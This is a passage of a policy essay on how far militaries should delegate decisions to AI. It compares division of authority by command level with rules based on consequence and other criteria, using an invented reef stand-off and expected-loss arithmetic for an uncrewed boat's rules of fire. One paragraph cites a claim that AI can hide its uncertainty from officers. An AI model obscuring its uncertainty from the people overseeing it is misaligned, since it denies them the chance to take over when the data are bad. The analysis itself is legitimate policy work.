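*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, the National Defense University institute that also published *Losing the Loop*, argues for human control without a division by level. It calls for people at every level to be able to start, monitor, redirect and stop a machine's actions. This would address the worry about tactical acts with strategic effects, but it isn't possible in engagements that end before a person can react.

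### When each side fears the other's machines

Xu and Yang described competition over military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on what a country loses by delegating decisions to AI.

Suppose handing a set of decisions to machines gives a country an advantage worth six points, whatever its rival does. If the added risk of accidents takes away two points, the country gains four by delegating, and both countries will probably do so. If the risk takes away nine, it loses three by delegating and should refuse even if its rival delegates. Missile defence may be closer to the first case, because the gain in speed is large and most mistakes are limited. Starting a war is closer to the second. The pressure to copy a rival should therefore be weaker at the strategic level if leaders judge the risks correctly, though a frightened leader may not.

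This fear can take hold even if the rival delegates no decisions to machines. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes a US announcement of 1 May that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to deploy advanced AI on classified military networks. The announcement described the AI as helping personnel make decisions, not replacing them. But Chinese planners can't see how American officers use the software. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the PLA, since they can't see how often its officers correct their software.

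Talks might reduce this fear. Xi and his American counterpart agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Since 2019 a Tsinghua research centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security, and each has published three reports on terminology. Shared terms are a modest but useful achievement, because two governments can't keep a promise about "human control" if they mean different things by it.

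Dividing decisions by command level could help here too. The two governments have already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which sits at the top of the strategic level. They would find it much harder to agree on limits for drones and missile batteries, where delegation brings larger military gains and violations are easier to hide.

### Other ways to divide authority

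An army could sort decisions by something other than level. The table shows four possible rules.

| Rule | A machine may decide when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A mistake would do limited harm | Someone has to judge the harm in advance |
| Reversibility | A person can still undo the action | It would rule out automatic missile defence |
| Available time | A person would be too slow | Some of the most dangerous decisions are also the most urgent |
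| Information quality | The data are good enough | Planted data can look excellent |

Versions of these rules already appear in the literature. Zhang Long's threshold for wider replanning is based on consequences, but only those for the mission, and sinking a neutral ship might not affect the mission at all.

Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high, and would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. A crisis at sea can be both risky and urgent, and they don't explain which consideration should then take priority.

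A rule based on information quality would often give similar answers to a division by command level, because the false reports that Jaehwan Lim worries about would distort campaign planning much more than sensor-based targeting. But if AI hides uncertainty, as a PLA Daily article argued on 5 November 2026, officers applying the rule may not notice when the data are bad and they should take over.

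Another possibility is to divide work by how well fixed rules can describe it. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang proposed this for war games in 2020, on the same newspaper page as Xu and Yang. Computers would calculate movement and energy use, while people would handle command decisions and damage. Hu and Wang complained that a game becomes less useful when programs dominate it and people can intervene only a little. Their rule suited the software of 2020, which needed every part of a problem set out beforehand. Today's general-purpose models can handle work that is much less structured, so the rule would now reserve fewer tasks for people.

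### One crisis under two rules

The invented case below compares a strict division by command level with a rule based on consequence. Under the consequence rule, a person must approve any act that could start or widen a war, and machines may decide everything else.

Chinese and foreign ships are in a stand-off near a disputed reef, and nobody has fired. One of China's uncrewed patrol boats detects an unidentified underwater craft 3 kilometres away, approaching at 10 metres a second. It might be armed, or it might be surveying the seabed. Meanwhile, the theatre headquarters is moving missile launchers and sharing out its supply ships.

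| Decision | Level | Who decides by level | Who decides by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patrol boat turns away | Tactical | Software | Software |
| Whether it fires at the craft | Tactical | Software | A person |
| Which supply ship refuels which group | Operational | The theatre commander | Software |
| Whether to move launchers to the coast opposite the reef | Operational | The theatre commander | A person |
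| Whether to begin a blockade | Strategic | The CMC | The CMC |

The rules differ on who decides whether to fire at the craft and who decides on refuelling. Under the consequence rule, the theatre commander doesn't have to do the routine refuelling calculation, and a person decides whether to fire, since firing could start a war.

A person has time to make that decision. The craft will arrive in 300 seconds. If the boat needs 60 seconds to send its data to an officer and must fire at least 60 seconds before the craft arrives, the officer has 180 seconds to decide.

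The boat needs an instruction for what to do if the link fails and no answer comes. Suppose that losing the boat counts as a loss of one point and a war as a loss of 1,000. Firing at a hostile craft saves the boat, while firing at a harmless one has a 5% chance of starting a war, an expected loss of 50 points. (This leaves out the risk that even a justified shot could widen the conflict.) If the software estimates a 90% chance that the craft is hostile, firing has an expected gain of 0.9 points and an expected loss of 5. The boat should hold fire unless that estimate is above about 98%. A general rule that let machines act at 90% confidence would let the boat fire even though the expected loss is more than five times the expected gain.

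The calculation changes if the craft is approaching a crewed ship valued at 100 points. Firing is then better if the chance that the craft is hostile is above one in three. The decision is still tactical, and a mistake could still start a war, but the right instruction for what to do when the link breaks is very different.

Supporters of division by level could point out that Yuan Yun's group made an exception for politically sensitive operations, which it wanted people to command directly even at the tactical level. With that exception, both rules would give a person the decision to fire. But the exception depends on consequences, not level, and someone has to recognise that the operation is sensitive before the boat meets the craft.

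The main difficulty with using consequence alone is that a headquarters may not know how much harm a mistake could do until the situation develops, whereas it knows in advance which level a decision belongs to. If software judges the potential harm, it can wrongly classify a case as minor and keep it from reaching a person.
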